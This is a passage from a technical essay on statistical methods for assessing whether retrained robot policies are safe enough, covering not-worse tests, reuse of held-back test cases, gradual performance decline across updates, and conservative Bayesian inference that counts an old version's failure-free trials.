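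This limit remains even if the two versions agree on every trial. B's failure probability can exceed A's by no more than the chance that B fails a task A would have passed. If that never happens in n pairs, the chance is at most about 3/n. Ruling out an increase of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 pairs with no such case, which is as many trials of B as a fresh test would need. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses a paired test on 3,000 scenarios to check whether each of 25 policies is worse than a reference by less than 5 points. Even a policy that matched the reference on every scenario could have been up to 0.23 points worse, after correcting for the number of policies tested.

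A's clean record doesn't help establish a relative claim either. If A passed 30,000 trials without a failure, its failure probability could be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a billion, so the developer can't tell what twice that probability would be.

To draw conclusions about rare failures from a few hundred trials, the developer has to assume that the rate of those failures changes with the rate of something more common. Task success is a poor choice for that more common measure. In the larger experiment by Luo and colleagues, fine-tuning on the learned reward raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% while wrong-drawer openings nearly tripled, so a developer comparing only success rates would have approved the new version.

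Comparing near misses is more promising. Suppose the arm passes within 5 cm of a person in 2% of tasks, and one such pass in 200 ends in a harmful contact, which makes the failure probability 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a doubling of near misses takes about 600 trials of each version, compared with 124,000 for harmful contacts. But this rules out a doubling of harmful contacts only if a near miss is no more likely to end in one than before, and fine-tuning that made the arm faster could make it more likely. An assessor who can defend the assumption has grounds for some confidence φ that B is no worse than A, which a method for carrying over A's trials needs as an input.

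## Using the same test cases for many versions

A test that compares one new version with one old version has a known chance of approving a worse policy, typically 5%. But a developer who releases a version every month repeats the test, often on the same cases, and sees each result before training the next version. The chance of a false approval then grows, and the results become a poorer measure of how the robot performs in real work. This problem is separate from carryover, because it arises even when every version runs all the cases itself and none of the old version's results count towards the new one.

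### How repeated use misleads

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies several causes of false approvals. One is picking the best of several candidates. If ten checkpoints all succeed 90% of the time and the developer runs each on 200 cases, the best score will be about 3 percentage points too high on average. Testing many updates also makes a false approval more likely. If each of twelve monthly updates is just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

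Both problems would arise even if every version were tested on new cases. Reusing the cases adds another problem, because the developer adapts to earlier results. The next version then depends on the test cases, but an ordinary statistical test assumes the two are independent. Even if nobody trains on the cases, keeping whichever version passed and building on it can create this dependence. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) therefore lets updates share a test set without further correction only if no training or promotion decision depended on that set.

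*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who deliberately exploits the test data. The model predicted a yes-or-no outcome from 100 measurements, of which only six mattered. It started with the ideal weights, so no change could improve it. The developer changed the weight of one irrelevant measurement at a time and tested each change on the same 100 cases. After an approval, the developer moved that weight further in the same direction.

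With 50 modifications, each tested at a nominal 10% error rate, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of simulations. The tests also indicated that the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

### Telling developers only whether a version passed

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to give the developer a one-bit answer, approve or reject. Suppose the developer has a fixed way of responding to these answers. The first version can't depend on the test data. The second can take two forms, one for each answer to the first test, and the third can take four. Over T versions, the number of possible tests is

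1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1.

The developer follows only one path through this tree. But if the tester limits the total chance of a false approval across the tree, the limit holds for every path. The tester can do this without knowing what the other branches would have contained.

The simplest way to do this is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance evenly among the possible tests. With 15 versions there are 32,767 of them, so a total allowance of 10% leaves about 3 in a million for each. That sounds prohibitive, but the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, give the formula

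n = (H ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²)

for H uses of a test set, a total error allowance δ and a tolerance ε. If δ is 0.0001 and ε is 5 percentage points, each extra use adds about 139 cases, and 32 uses require 6,279. A 1-point tolerance raises that to 156,955. If the developers learn no results until all 32 uses are over, they can't adapt, and about 2,500 cases are enough at the 5-point tolerance.

Engineers usually want more than one bit of feedback, such as a score for each task or a video of each failure. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions if there are a few fixed criteria. With many criteria, it may have to grow with the square root of that number, which is much faster.

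### Passing on the error allowance

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. In Feng and colleagues' improved methods, when a version is approved, its share of the error allowance is added to later tests. This is safe because the aim is to limit the chance of making at least one false approval. If the approved version was acceptable, approving it was not an error, so its share is still available. If it was unacceptable, a false approval has already happened, and later ones don't change whether there was at least one.

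With two versions and a total allowance of 10%, there are three possible tests, so each starts with 3.3%. If the first version passes, the tester can test the second at 6.7%, and if it fails, at 3.3%. The developer may also divide the allowance unevenly in advance. A developer who expects every version to pass could put the full 10% on the first test and carry it forward after each pass, but the first failure would leave no allowance for later versions.

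The tester can relax the thresholds further because successive versions tend to make the same mistakes. If version 3 has just failed and version 4 is almost identical, testing version 4 adds little to the chance of a false approval. One method calculates how much looser the threshold can be after a run of rejections. In another, the developer specifies an exact retraining procedure in advance, somewhat like an FDA change plan. The tester runs the versions that this procedure would produce and keeps their results secret. The real versions need less correction the more closely they resemble the planned ones.

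Feng and colleagues compared the methods in a second simulation, where the model kept learning from new data and most updates were improvements. The test set had 800 cases and could be used for up to 15 tests. The average number of approved modifications was 2 with plain Bonferroni, 4.5 when the allowance was passed on, 5 when correlation was also accounted for, and 5.5 with a retraining plan. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with plain Bonferroni. Most of the extra approvals came from passing on the allowance, which is the easiest change to make. On records of intensive-care patients, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller.

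One-bit answers also work when an AI system proposes the updates. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Every change their rule approved was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of the changes approved under other rules were not. Their final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. Their correction is smaller when approvals are rare. After 19 rounds with one candidate each, only 171 of the 524,288 possible histories contain exactly two approvals.

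### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can make a policy much worse without any false approvals, because a not-worse test permits a small loss at each update. If twenty updates each lose a permitted 0.5 percentage points relative to the previous version, the success rate falls by 10 points. If each update may raise the failure probability to 1.1 times that of the previous version, twenty updates can multiply it by 1.1^20, or about 6.7. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) limits the chance of any false approval over an unlimited series of updates, but each approved update may still lose up to its tolerance.

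Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, with a margin of 5 points on both sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one version to the next. Both measures were 79% for the original model. They ended near 72% when the approval rule compared each version only with the last approved one, and near 78% when it compared every version with the original.

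Comparing each new version with a fixed reference therefore stops the gradual decline, but it doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. Comparing them only with the original let the final model fall to about 75%, while comparing them with the last approved version kept it at 80%. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend requiring a new version to pass against every earlier approved version, which gave 78% in the first simulation and 80% in the second. The tester doesn't have to divide the error allowance among these comparisons, because the new version must pass all of them.

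Rerunning every old version on a robot would be expensive. A reasonable substitute is to compare each new version, task by task, with the original and with the best version since.

Sooner or later the reference itself will need replacing, for instance because it no longer runs on the current control software. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one before the switch. If the tolerances in these tests are ρ₁ to ρ_K, and the current version may be worse than the current reference by at most ε, then

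total loss since the original ≤ ε + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K.

Suppose the developer replaces the reference after the fifth, tenth and fifteenth of the twenty updates, and every tolerance is 0.5 points. The total loss is then at most 2 points instead of 10.

Lonkar proves that the bound holds with the stated confidence if every test uses fresh samples and the scoring and mix of tasks stay the same. The method has been tested only in simulations, which covered biased scoring but not a chain of references. It can also require many observations. In Lonkar's planning example, the first test takes about 84,600, four-fifths of them to check the scoring.

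### Tuning to the scenes

A model gives the same answers every time it is run on the medical studies' stored records, but a robot can succeed in one run and fail in the next, as Cowling's retests showed. Each physical trial is therefore a new random sample, even in a familiar scene. Developers can tune a policy to the scenes but not to chance events in earlier runs. In a simulator with fixed random seeds, they can tune it to both.

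Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, looked for both kinds of tuning in simulation. In CALVIN, a widely used benchmark, a robot tries to complete sequences of five tasks. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the standard test always puts them in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues varied the positions within the training range, a policy called X-VLA completed 3.14 tasks on average instead of 4.17. The averages for two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50. But drawing new task sequences from the official generator, with the usual block positions, changed the averages by at most 0.11.

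The policies had fitted the narrow range of conditions in the test more than the particular cases sampled. Held-back cases from the same generator would not have revealed this, so a developer should vary the conditions that are constant across the reused cases.

Evidence from other fields suggests that ordinary developers do less harm by reusing test cases than the developer in Feng and colleagues' simulation. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of Kaggle machine-learning contests that found little sign of serious overfitting to reused test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt well-known test sets. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. These results offer little reassurance about a suite of 200 robot scenes that the same team uses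 every week, because small test sets are easier to overfit.

### Held-back cases and a replacement schedule

The 2026 RoboEval challenge, a simulated contest for two-armed robots, used held-back cases to choose its winner. Entrants scored their own policies on 50 published starting positions per task, which the rules forbade them to tune on. The top three scored 0.987, 0.986 and 0.987. The organisers then ran the same policies on 1,000 unpublished positions per task, where they scored 0.988, 0.982 and 0.978. The drop in the third score doesn't prove that the entrant tuned on the published positions, because a score from 50 positions per task can easily be off by 0.005. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the winning entry. Larchenko adopted a change only if it won again on positions that hadn't been used to choose it.

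A robot developer can keep an open test suite that includes the failures of earlier versions, and let engineers study every video. Someone outside the training team should hold a second set of cases, drawn at random from the operational profile, and report only whether each version passed. Drawing cases at random can expose updates that do well only on a fixed list. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), it led testers to reject twelve updates to an AI system for analysing drug studies, because the updates made too many false-positive errors at sample sizes that a fixed grid would have skipped.

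If a held-back case reveals a harmful failure, the engineers need to see the case. Seeing it gives them more than one bit of information, so the developer should move the old cases to the open suite and draw new ones. Otherwise, Renggli and colleagues' system suggests a routine of fixing the number of uses in advance, raising an alarm when they run out, and then giving the old cases to the developers.

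How often to replace the cases depends on what the trials cost. Suppose a company tests twelve versions a year and accepts a 5% chance of any false approval during the year. The table applies a plain Bonferroni correction to the earlier examples, a not-worse test with 90% success and a 5-point margin, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 from failure-free trials:

| New held-back cases | Possible tests in a year | Trials of each version for the not-worse test | Failure-free trials of each version for 1 in 10,000 |
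|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 4,095 | 1,840 | 113,000 |
| Every six months | 126 | 1,270 | 78,000 |
| Every three months | 28 | 1,020 | 63,000 |
| Every month | 12 | 870 | 55,000 |

The 5% error probability is divided equally among the possible tests. With monthly replacement, for example, there are 12 tests, so the 3 in the 3/n bound becomes −ln(0.05/12), or about 5.5. Without any correction, the two figures would be 445 and 30,000.

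For medical software, reusing cases saves money because collecting patient records costs much more than running a model on them. On a physical robot, the runs are the main expense, and keeping one set of cases all year requires about twice as many runs as drawing new cases every month. Replacing the cases every three months takes only about 16% more runs than monthly replacement, so it's a sensible default where new scenes are slow to set up.

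## Counting old trials when the new version is probably no worse

An assessor who is fairly sure that version B fails no more often than version A can use A's failure-free trials as evidence about B. Let X_A and X_B be the two unknown failure probabilities, and let φ be the assessor's probability that X_B is no higher than X_A. Zhao and colleagues prove that if φ is 1, every trial of A counts as a full trial of B. If φ is slightly below 1, A's trials may replace most of the new trials or none of them, and can even increase the number required. The assessor can calculate which of these happens using conservative Bayesian inference.

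### Worst-case beliefs about one version

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible values of the failure probability. Few assessors can defend one, and when no trial fails, the answer depends heavily on the details they had to invent. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few beliefs they can defend. It calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after the trials.

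Suppose the assessor wants to show that a policy's failure probability is at most p = 1 in 1,000. Before the trials, they are 90% sure (θ = 0.9) that the developers have met a stricter goal, ε = 1 in 100,000. This confidence might come from simulations or from a simple separate safeguard such as a force limiter. The assessor has no other beliefs about the failure probability.

The worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, because a policy there is more likely to fail a trial than any other policy that meets the goal, so a clean record supports it least. It puts the other 10% just above p. A policy there misses the requirement, but by so little that it passes trials more often than any other policy that misses it. After n failure-free trials, Bayes' theorem gives

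confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For 95% confidence, the ratio of the first term in the denominator to the second must reach 19. The ratio starts at 9, and each trial multiplies it by about 1.00099, so the assessor needs 755 trials. The 3/n rule would require about 3,000.

The saving comes entirely from θ. An assessor who was only 50% sure that the policy met the goal would need 2,973 trials, and one who was 10% sure would need 5,191. No number of trials could support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief that the failure probability is lower than ε.

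### Adding the old version

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the method to two versions. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that A meets the goal, 90% sure that B does, and 95% sure that B is no worse than A. A prior now assigns a probability to each pair of values (X_A, X_B).

The worst prior again consists of a few points, which the assessor can find one at a time:

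1. There is a 5% chance that B is worse than A. The worst case is that A never fails and B just misses the requirement, because A's trials can then never count against this possibility.
2. A meets the goal with probability 90%, and the first point has used 5% of that. In the other 85%, B is no worse than A, so it meets the goal too. The worst case is that both are exactly at ε.
3. B must also meet the goal with probability 90%, which leaves 5% to place where A misses it. The worst case is that A fails every time, because a single successful trial of A then rules this point out, and the assessor loses 5% that was in B's favour.
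4. In the last 5%, both versions miss the goal and B is no worse than A. The worst case is that both just miss the requirement.

| Failure probability of A | Failure probability of B | Prior probability | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just above p | 5% | 1 − φ |
| ε | ε | 85% | φ + θ − 1 |
| 1 | ε | 5% | 1 − φ |
| Just above p | Just above p | 5% | φ − θ |

Suppose A has passed n_A trials and B has passed n_B, with no failures. The point where A always fails drops out after the first trial of A, and the confidence that B meets the requirement is G / (G + H), where

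G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

H = (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n_B + (φ − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B).

This formula holds when φ is at least θ and θ is above one half. For other combinations of beliefs, *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows how to find the worst prior by linear programming.

Solving for n_B at 95% confidence gives the number of new trials:

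| Failure-free trials of A | Failure-free trials of B needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 755 |
| 1 | 812 |
| 100 | 764 |
| 1,000 | 439 |
| 5,000 | 170 |
| 30,000 | 416 |
| 100,000 | 1,122 |

With 5,000 old trials, the assessor saves 585 new ones, about one for every eight or nine old trials. This is close to the largest possible saving, which comes at about 4,600 old trials, when the assessor needs 169 new ones. With fewer than about 120 old trials or more than about 63,600, the assessor would need fewer new trials if they ignored A.

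The assumption that B meets the goal with 90% probability may be hard to defend for a newly trained policy. Zhao and colleagues' earlier version of the method omits this assumption and uses θ only for A. With 5,000 old trials, it requires 177 new ones instead of 170, so dropping the assumption about B adds few trials when A has a long record.

### Why a longer clean record can hurt

The first few thousand trials of A help because they make it less likely that both versions just miss the requirement. If A failed on average once in 1,000 tasks, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing all of 4,600 trials. Trials of A beyond that number would help little more.

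Further trials mainly change the relative weights of the two points where A is good. A has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 trials if its failure probability is ε, and is certain to pass them if it never fails. A clean record therefore shifts belief towards a perfect A, which in the worst prior is paired with a B that misses the requirement. The weight of the 85% point shrinks to 31%, while the weight of the 5% point stays the same. Between these two points alone, the chance that B is inadequate rises from 5/(85 + 5), or about 6%, to 5/(31 + 5), or about 14%. From there on, every 99 additional trials of A add about one to the number of trials B needs.

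Zhao and colleagues call this stage "too good to be true". In their example, an autonomous vehicle needs 69 million miles without a fatality to support a claim that it is as safe as a human driver. After an update, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own if φ is 99%, but 170 million if φ is 80%, far more than the old version needed.

The assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out the possibility that an excellent A makes an inadequate B more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience rarely supports such a belief, and they recommend treating an absurd worst case as a reason to look for evidence that the assessor has left out. For instance, some changes can only remove failures, and a developer who can show that theirs is such a change has grounds for ruling this case out.

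The assessor can also avoid this problem by claiming that φ doesn't depend on A's failure probability. Salako and colleagues prove that A's clean record then can't change φ. In the robot example, the confidence that B meets the requirement would stay at about 95% or higher however many old trials the assessor added, because B could miss the requirement only if it were worse than A or if A missed it too.

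For retraining, this claim is doubtful. A policy that never fails can only stay the same or get worse, while a poor policy has plenty of room to improve. It's therefore reasonable to expect φ to be lower when A is very good, though the worst prior exaggerates this pattern.

Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose a form of prior belief because it gives the most favourable result. Reporting only 4,600 of the 100,000 old trials for the same reason would be no better.

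### How much depends on φ

The number of new trials changes very quickly with φ. The table keeps the other beliefs from the robot example:

| φ | New trials after 5,000 old ones | New trials after 30,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 924 | 1,177 |
| 93% | 530 | 779 |
| 95% | 170 | 416 |
| 96% | 0 | 179 |
| 97% | 0 | 0 |

The first row comes from a different worst prior, which applies when φ is no higher than θ. The assessor is already 90% confident that B meets the goal, and a weaker belief that B is no worse than A adds nothing. The assessor then still needs at least 755 new trials, however many old ones there are.

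At the other end of the table, the calculation allows the assessor to approve B without running it at all. That would mean deploying an untested policy because of the difference between a φ of 95% and one of 96%, and nobody can measure φ that precisely. An assessor should repeat the calculation with φ several points lower and require enough new trials to cover that case.

### Doubts about independent trials

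The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign a probability to failures and successes clustering. In their example of a nuclear protection system, a 5% chance of clustering makes little difference at first. But as failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative confidence rises more slowly than under independence, peaks, and then falls towards zero.

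An example with one version shows why. Suppose the assessor's 10% doubt about a policy includes a 1% chance that it just misses the requirement and that its trials all turn out alike. Such a policy has a 99.9% chance of passing the whole series, however long it is, while a good policy at ε is less likely to pass a longer series. If the policy passes every trial, the assessor's confidence in it is 98.8% after 5,000 trials, 97.1% after 100,000 and only 0.4% after a million.

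A very long clean record should prompt the assessor to check whether something in the test set-up is hiding failures. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are easier than real use and checks that miss failures. For example, a robot's contact sensor might have stopped recording, or an operator might have been moving fragile objects out of the way. The assessor should rule out such causes before counting the old trials, because a single undetected fault in the tests behind A's large record can also undermine the claim about B.

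The opposite possibility, that a failure makes the next trial more likely to succeed, had no visible effect on their results. An assessor can therefore focus on whatever could make many trials succeed together.

### When the old version has failed

The two-version formula covers only failure-free records, but developers often retrain a policy because it failed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the case with failures for a single system. The assessor assigns a probability to each of several ranges in which the system's failure probability could lie. The method then finds the lowest chance, consistent with those beliefs, that the system will complete its next m tasks without failure.

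They compare this with ordinary Bayesian inference from a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. Under that prior, a system needs 4,602 failure-free trials to have a 99% chance of completing the next 46 tasks. Suppose the assessor keeps only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those totals requires 46,861 trials. So the first result appears strong mostly because of how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range, which an assessor could rarely defend.

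Their figures also show that starting over after a failure isn't always the cautious choice, because it discards the failure along with the successful trials. Suppose A fails on its 2,000th trial, and the developer fine-tunes it and resets the count. Under the uniform prior, B then needs 4,602 failure-free trials. If the assessor instead assumes that the fix changed nothing and counts both versions together, they need 9,229 trials in total with only that one failure, so B needs 7,229 failure-free trials.

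For such a calculation, the assessor needs to know what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that record failures but not their type, such as whether a safety monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake. They find that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still make dangerously optimistic claims. A robot log that records only "failed" could likewise mix emergency stops, dropped loads and collisions, which retraining may affect differently.

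### What a no-worse claim does not justify

An assessor could more simply use what they know about A as the prior for B. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this can be too optimistic even when B is certainly no worse than A (φ = 1), although it looks cautious in that case.

Suppose the assessor believes A's failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and uses this belief as the prior for B. If B then passes 1,000 trials, the assessor can almost rule out the higher probability, because a policy that fails once in 100 tasks would pass all 1,000 only about 4 times in 100,000. B's expected failure probability falls to about 1.4 in a million.

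But the assessor knows only that B is no worse than A. If A fails once in 100 tasks, B might fail only once in 1,000. That improvement would also make B's faults harder to detect. B would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, so the trials don't rule out this failure rate. The expected failure probability is then about 2.7 in 10,000, nearly 200 times higher.

Littlewood and colleagues calculate a less extreme case, using a smooth prior for A with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. After B passes 100,000 trials, its expected failure probability could be as high as 2.6 in 100,000, while using A's distribution as B's prior gives about 0.9 in 100,000.

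They also show how little a no-worse claim establishes before B has any trials. Suppose the assessor knows A's failure probability, p_A, exactly. With probability φ, B fails at most that often, and otherwise it could fail every time. The expected failure probability therefore satisfies

E[X_B] ≤ φp_A + (1 − φ) = 1 − (1 − p_A)φ.

If p_A is 1 in 10,000 and φ is 95%, this bound is about 5%. Perfect knowledge of A would barely reduce it, because nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt about B.

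Failure-free trials of B lower the bound quickly, but only to a certain level. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that A fails at most once in 1,000 tasks and 90% sure that B is no worse. The bound on B's expected failure probability is 0.51% after 10 failure-free trials of B and 0.104% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, because the assessor hasn't stated any belief that either version fails less often than once in 1,000 tasks. It could fall further if the assessor gave some probability to A being perfect, but that is hard to justify for a learned policy.

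A limit on how bad B could be helps much more at the start. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, recommends such backup claims, which still hold if the main claim is wrong. If the assessor could show that B fails in at most 1% of tasks even when it is worse than A, the bound would fall from 5% to 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. Strigini notes that a backup claim stops helping once there is enough experience of safe operation.

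### When the environment changes instead

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a vehicle that stays the same while its surroundings change. A is operation in a city in autumn and winter, and B is operation in the same city in spring and summer. They use θ = 80%, φ = 90%, ε = 1 in 10,000 and p = 1 in 1,000, and count driving scenarios instead of robot tasks.

For 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report a confidence of 0.844 with no winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Both figures are too high for the stated beliefs. The 2021 formula gives 0.847 with the winter record. Without one, the assessor has only the beliefs about B and its 200 scenarios, so the one-version calculation applies:

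0.8 × 0.9999^200 / (0.8 × 0.9999^200 + 0.2 × 0.999^200) ≈ 0.827.

The lowest confidence over all permitted priors can't be higher than the confidence from any one of them, and the priors behind 0.827 and 0.847 are permitted because they satisfy every stated belief. With 200 summer scenarios, no winter record, however long, raises the figure above about 0.858.

The paper also reports that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The 2021 formula gives about 163, so the published figure is conservative, although the confidences published with it are not. The figure applies only to these particular beliefs, so it isn't a general rule for robot developers.

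The justification for φ also differs when only the environment changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. This supports the claim that operation is no less safe in summer, but they chose 90% as a plausible value for φ and didn't calculate it from these shares.

For a robot with fixed weights, the developer can sometimes show directly that real use is no worse than the tests. In the earlier warehouse example, the failure probability nearly doubled when the share of trips through crowded aisles rose from 10% to 20%. If 20% of test trips go through crowded aisles and only 10% of real trips do, real use is no worse than the tests as long as crowded aisles are more dangerous, whatever the exact failure rates. Retraining changes those rates, so this argument can't show that a new version is no worse than the old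 one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work.

### Where φ could come from for a retrained policy

The best basis for φ would be a record of how often comparable updates have raised the failure probability. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses the operating experience of earlier similar systems in a related way. For a robot policy, the record should include updates that the developer rejected, and why. Zhou and colleagues describe self-improving systems that already store failed attempts alongside successful ones.

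The record of earlier updates would have to be long. If 20 earlier updates all left the policy no worse, the usual 95% upper bound on the share of harmful updates is 14%, which supports a φ of only 86%. Supporting a φ of 95% takes 59 updates without a harmful one, or almost five years of monthly releases.

It's also hard to know whether an earlier update was harmful. Suppose a fleet completes 1.2 million tasks a month and fails at one in 100,000, or about 12 a month. An update that raised the failure probability by half would increase that to about 18. Two months often differ by that much by chance, so a developer with a fleet this large still couldn't tell whether some updates were harmful, and one with only ten robots would learn much less.

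Direct comparisons can supplement the record, but passing a not-worse test at 95% confidence doesn't make φ, the probability that the new version is no worse, 95%. Suppose half of all candidate updates leave near misses unchanged and the other half double them, and that 80% of the first group and 5% of the second pass the test. Of the updates that pass, 0.40/(0.40 + 0.025), or 94%, leave near misses unchanged. If only one candidate in five left near misses unchanged, that share would be 80%.

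The assessor must then argue from near misses to harmful failures. If they have a further 10% doubt about that step, the two doubts together could reach 16%, which leaves a φ of 84%. With the beliefs in the robot example, that is too low for the old trials to reduce the number of new trials needed.

Expert judgment can take account of what the developer changed. For example, an expert might have more confidence in an update that replays old data than in one that trains only on new tasks. But Strigini warns that even the best analyses by the best people can't give complete confidence in a claimed accident probability, and that such claims are often wrong. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that for an ordinary bug fix, where programmers are more likely to improve the software than to harm it, an assessor could cautiously set φ to 50%. The old trials in the robot example are useless at that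 value too.

Formal guarantees might justify more reuse of old trials. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that finds a range of weights within which an updated model is certain to satisfy a stated requirement, such as a minimum level of performance on an earlier task. When the requirement concerns a distribution of inputs, the method can only check it on a finite sample, which leaves some chance of error. The developer would also have to express "no harmful contact" as a requirement the method can check, even though contact depends on a long series of actions and on how the objects move.

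Whatever the source, the assessor must not count evidence twice. The formula already includes A's clean record and B's trials, so if the assessor raised φ because B had just passed 170 trials, those trials shouldn't also count towards n_B. It is safest to write down φ, θ and the reasons for them before looking at either set of results.

Retraining with no safety purpose raises a different problem. Suppose A and B come from the same data and recipe but different random seeds. Before any trials, the assessor has no reason to think either is safer, so each is equally likely to have the lower failure probability. φ is then 50% plus half the chance of an exact tie. A φ of 95% would require a 90% chance that the two failure probabilities are exactly equal, which is hard to believe of two different networks, even though the difference between them might be far too small to matter.

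The assessor can avoid this by allowing a margin, such as claiming with 95% confidence that B fails at most twice as often as A. This moves the fourth point in the worst prior to where B still just misses the requirement but A fails half as often, so it takes more of A's trials to provide the same evidence against this possibility. With 5,000 old trials, the number of new trials needed rises from 170 to 243. For most retrained policies, the margin is worth the extra trials, because a small random increase in the failure probability no longer makes the claim false, and comparisons between versions also have to allow a margin.

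## Changes that can only remove failures, and safeguards left unchanged

If an assessor relies only on the claim that version B is no worse than version A, a very long clean record for A can lower the assessor's confidence in B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues solve this problem with a stronger premise, which they call unconditional improvement. Some changes to a robot satisfy this premise, but retraining the policy usually doesn't.

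### No worse, however safe the old version was

The premise is that B is no worse than A with probability φ, whatever A's failure probability turns out to be. For every possible value x,

P(X_B ≤ X_A, given that X_A = x) = φ.

If φ is 95%, an assessor who learned that A fails only once in a billion tasks would still be 95% sure that B does at least as well.

The track record of a development method usually can't support this. Suppose policies built with a new method have been safer than policies built with an old one in 95% of randomly chosen pairs. That justifies a φ of 95% when the assessor knows nothing else about A and B. But if A turns out to be the safest policy the old method produced, a typical policy from the new method may well be less safe.

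Adding protection to an unchanged policy is a better candidate. Suppose B is policy A plus an independent protective stop, which halts the arm when a scanner detects a person too close. Let U_A and U_B be the sets of tasks on which A and B cause harm. If the stop only ever prevents harm, every task in U_B is also in U_A. Salako and colleagues conclude that

p_B = Σ P(D) over U_B ≤ Σ P(D) over U_A = p_A,

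where P(D) is the chance of meeting task D in real use. Nobody needs to know which tasks belong to either set, so the argument works equally well for a good A and a bad one. Because robot policies choose actions partly at random, D has to include those random choices as well as the scene.

The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, covers the ways the stop could itself cause harm. An arm that freezes while pressing a person's hand against a table may keep pressing, and a sudden halt can shake a load loose. Salako and colleagues would estimate this doubt from how often added protection has made similar systems less safe.

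*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) reports something close to a direct test in simulation. A safety filter checked each policy's next half-second of movement in an exact copy of the simulator. If it predicted a violation, such as excessive contact force, it substituted another of the policy's candidate movements or a short lift. Across 2,627 pairs of runs with and without the filter, 477 unsafe runs became safe and 12 safe runs became unsafe. In 200 runs with the filter set to monitor without intervening, one result still changed, so chance could explain some or all of the 12.

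### How much a long old record can add

Under this premise, A's clean record can't change φ, so before any trials of B, the confidence that B is safe enough is at least φ multiplied by the confidence that A meets its goal. In the earlier robot example (θ = 90%, ε = 1 in 100,000, p = 1 in 1,000) with φ = 95%, the product is 91.2% after 1,000 failure-free trials of A and 94.9% after 5,000. It rises towards 95% as A's clean record grows but can't exceed 95%, because A's trials provide no evidence about whether the change itself went wrong.

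Trials of B can. For a very long clean record of A and n failure-free trials of B, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prove that the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n].

In the worst case behind this formula, A only just meets its goal, with failure probability ε. With probability φ, B also has failure probability ε; otherwise, B just misses the requirement. The formula is the same as the one-version formula from the previous section, with φ in place of θ.

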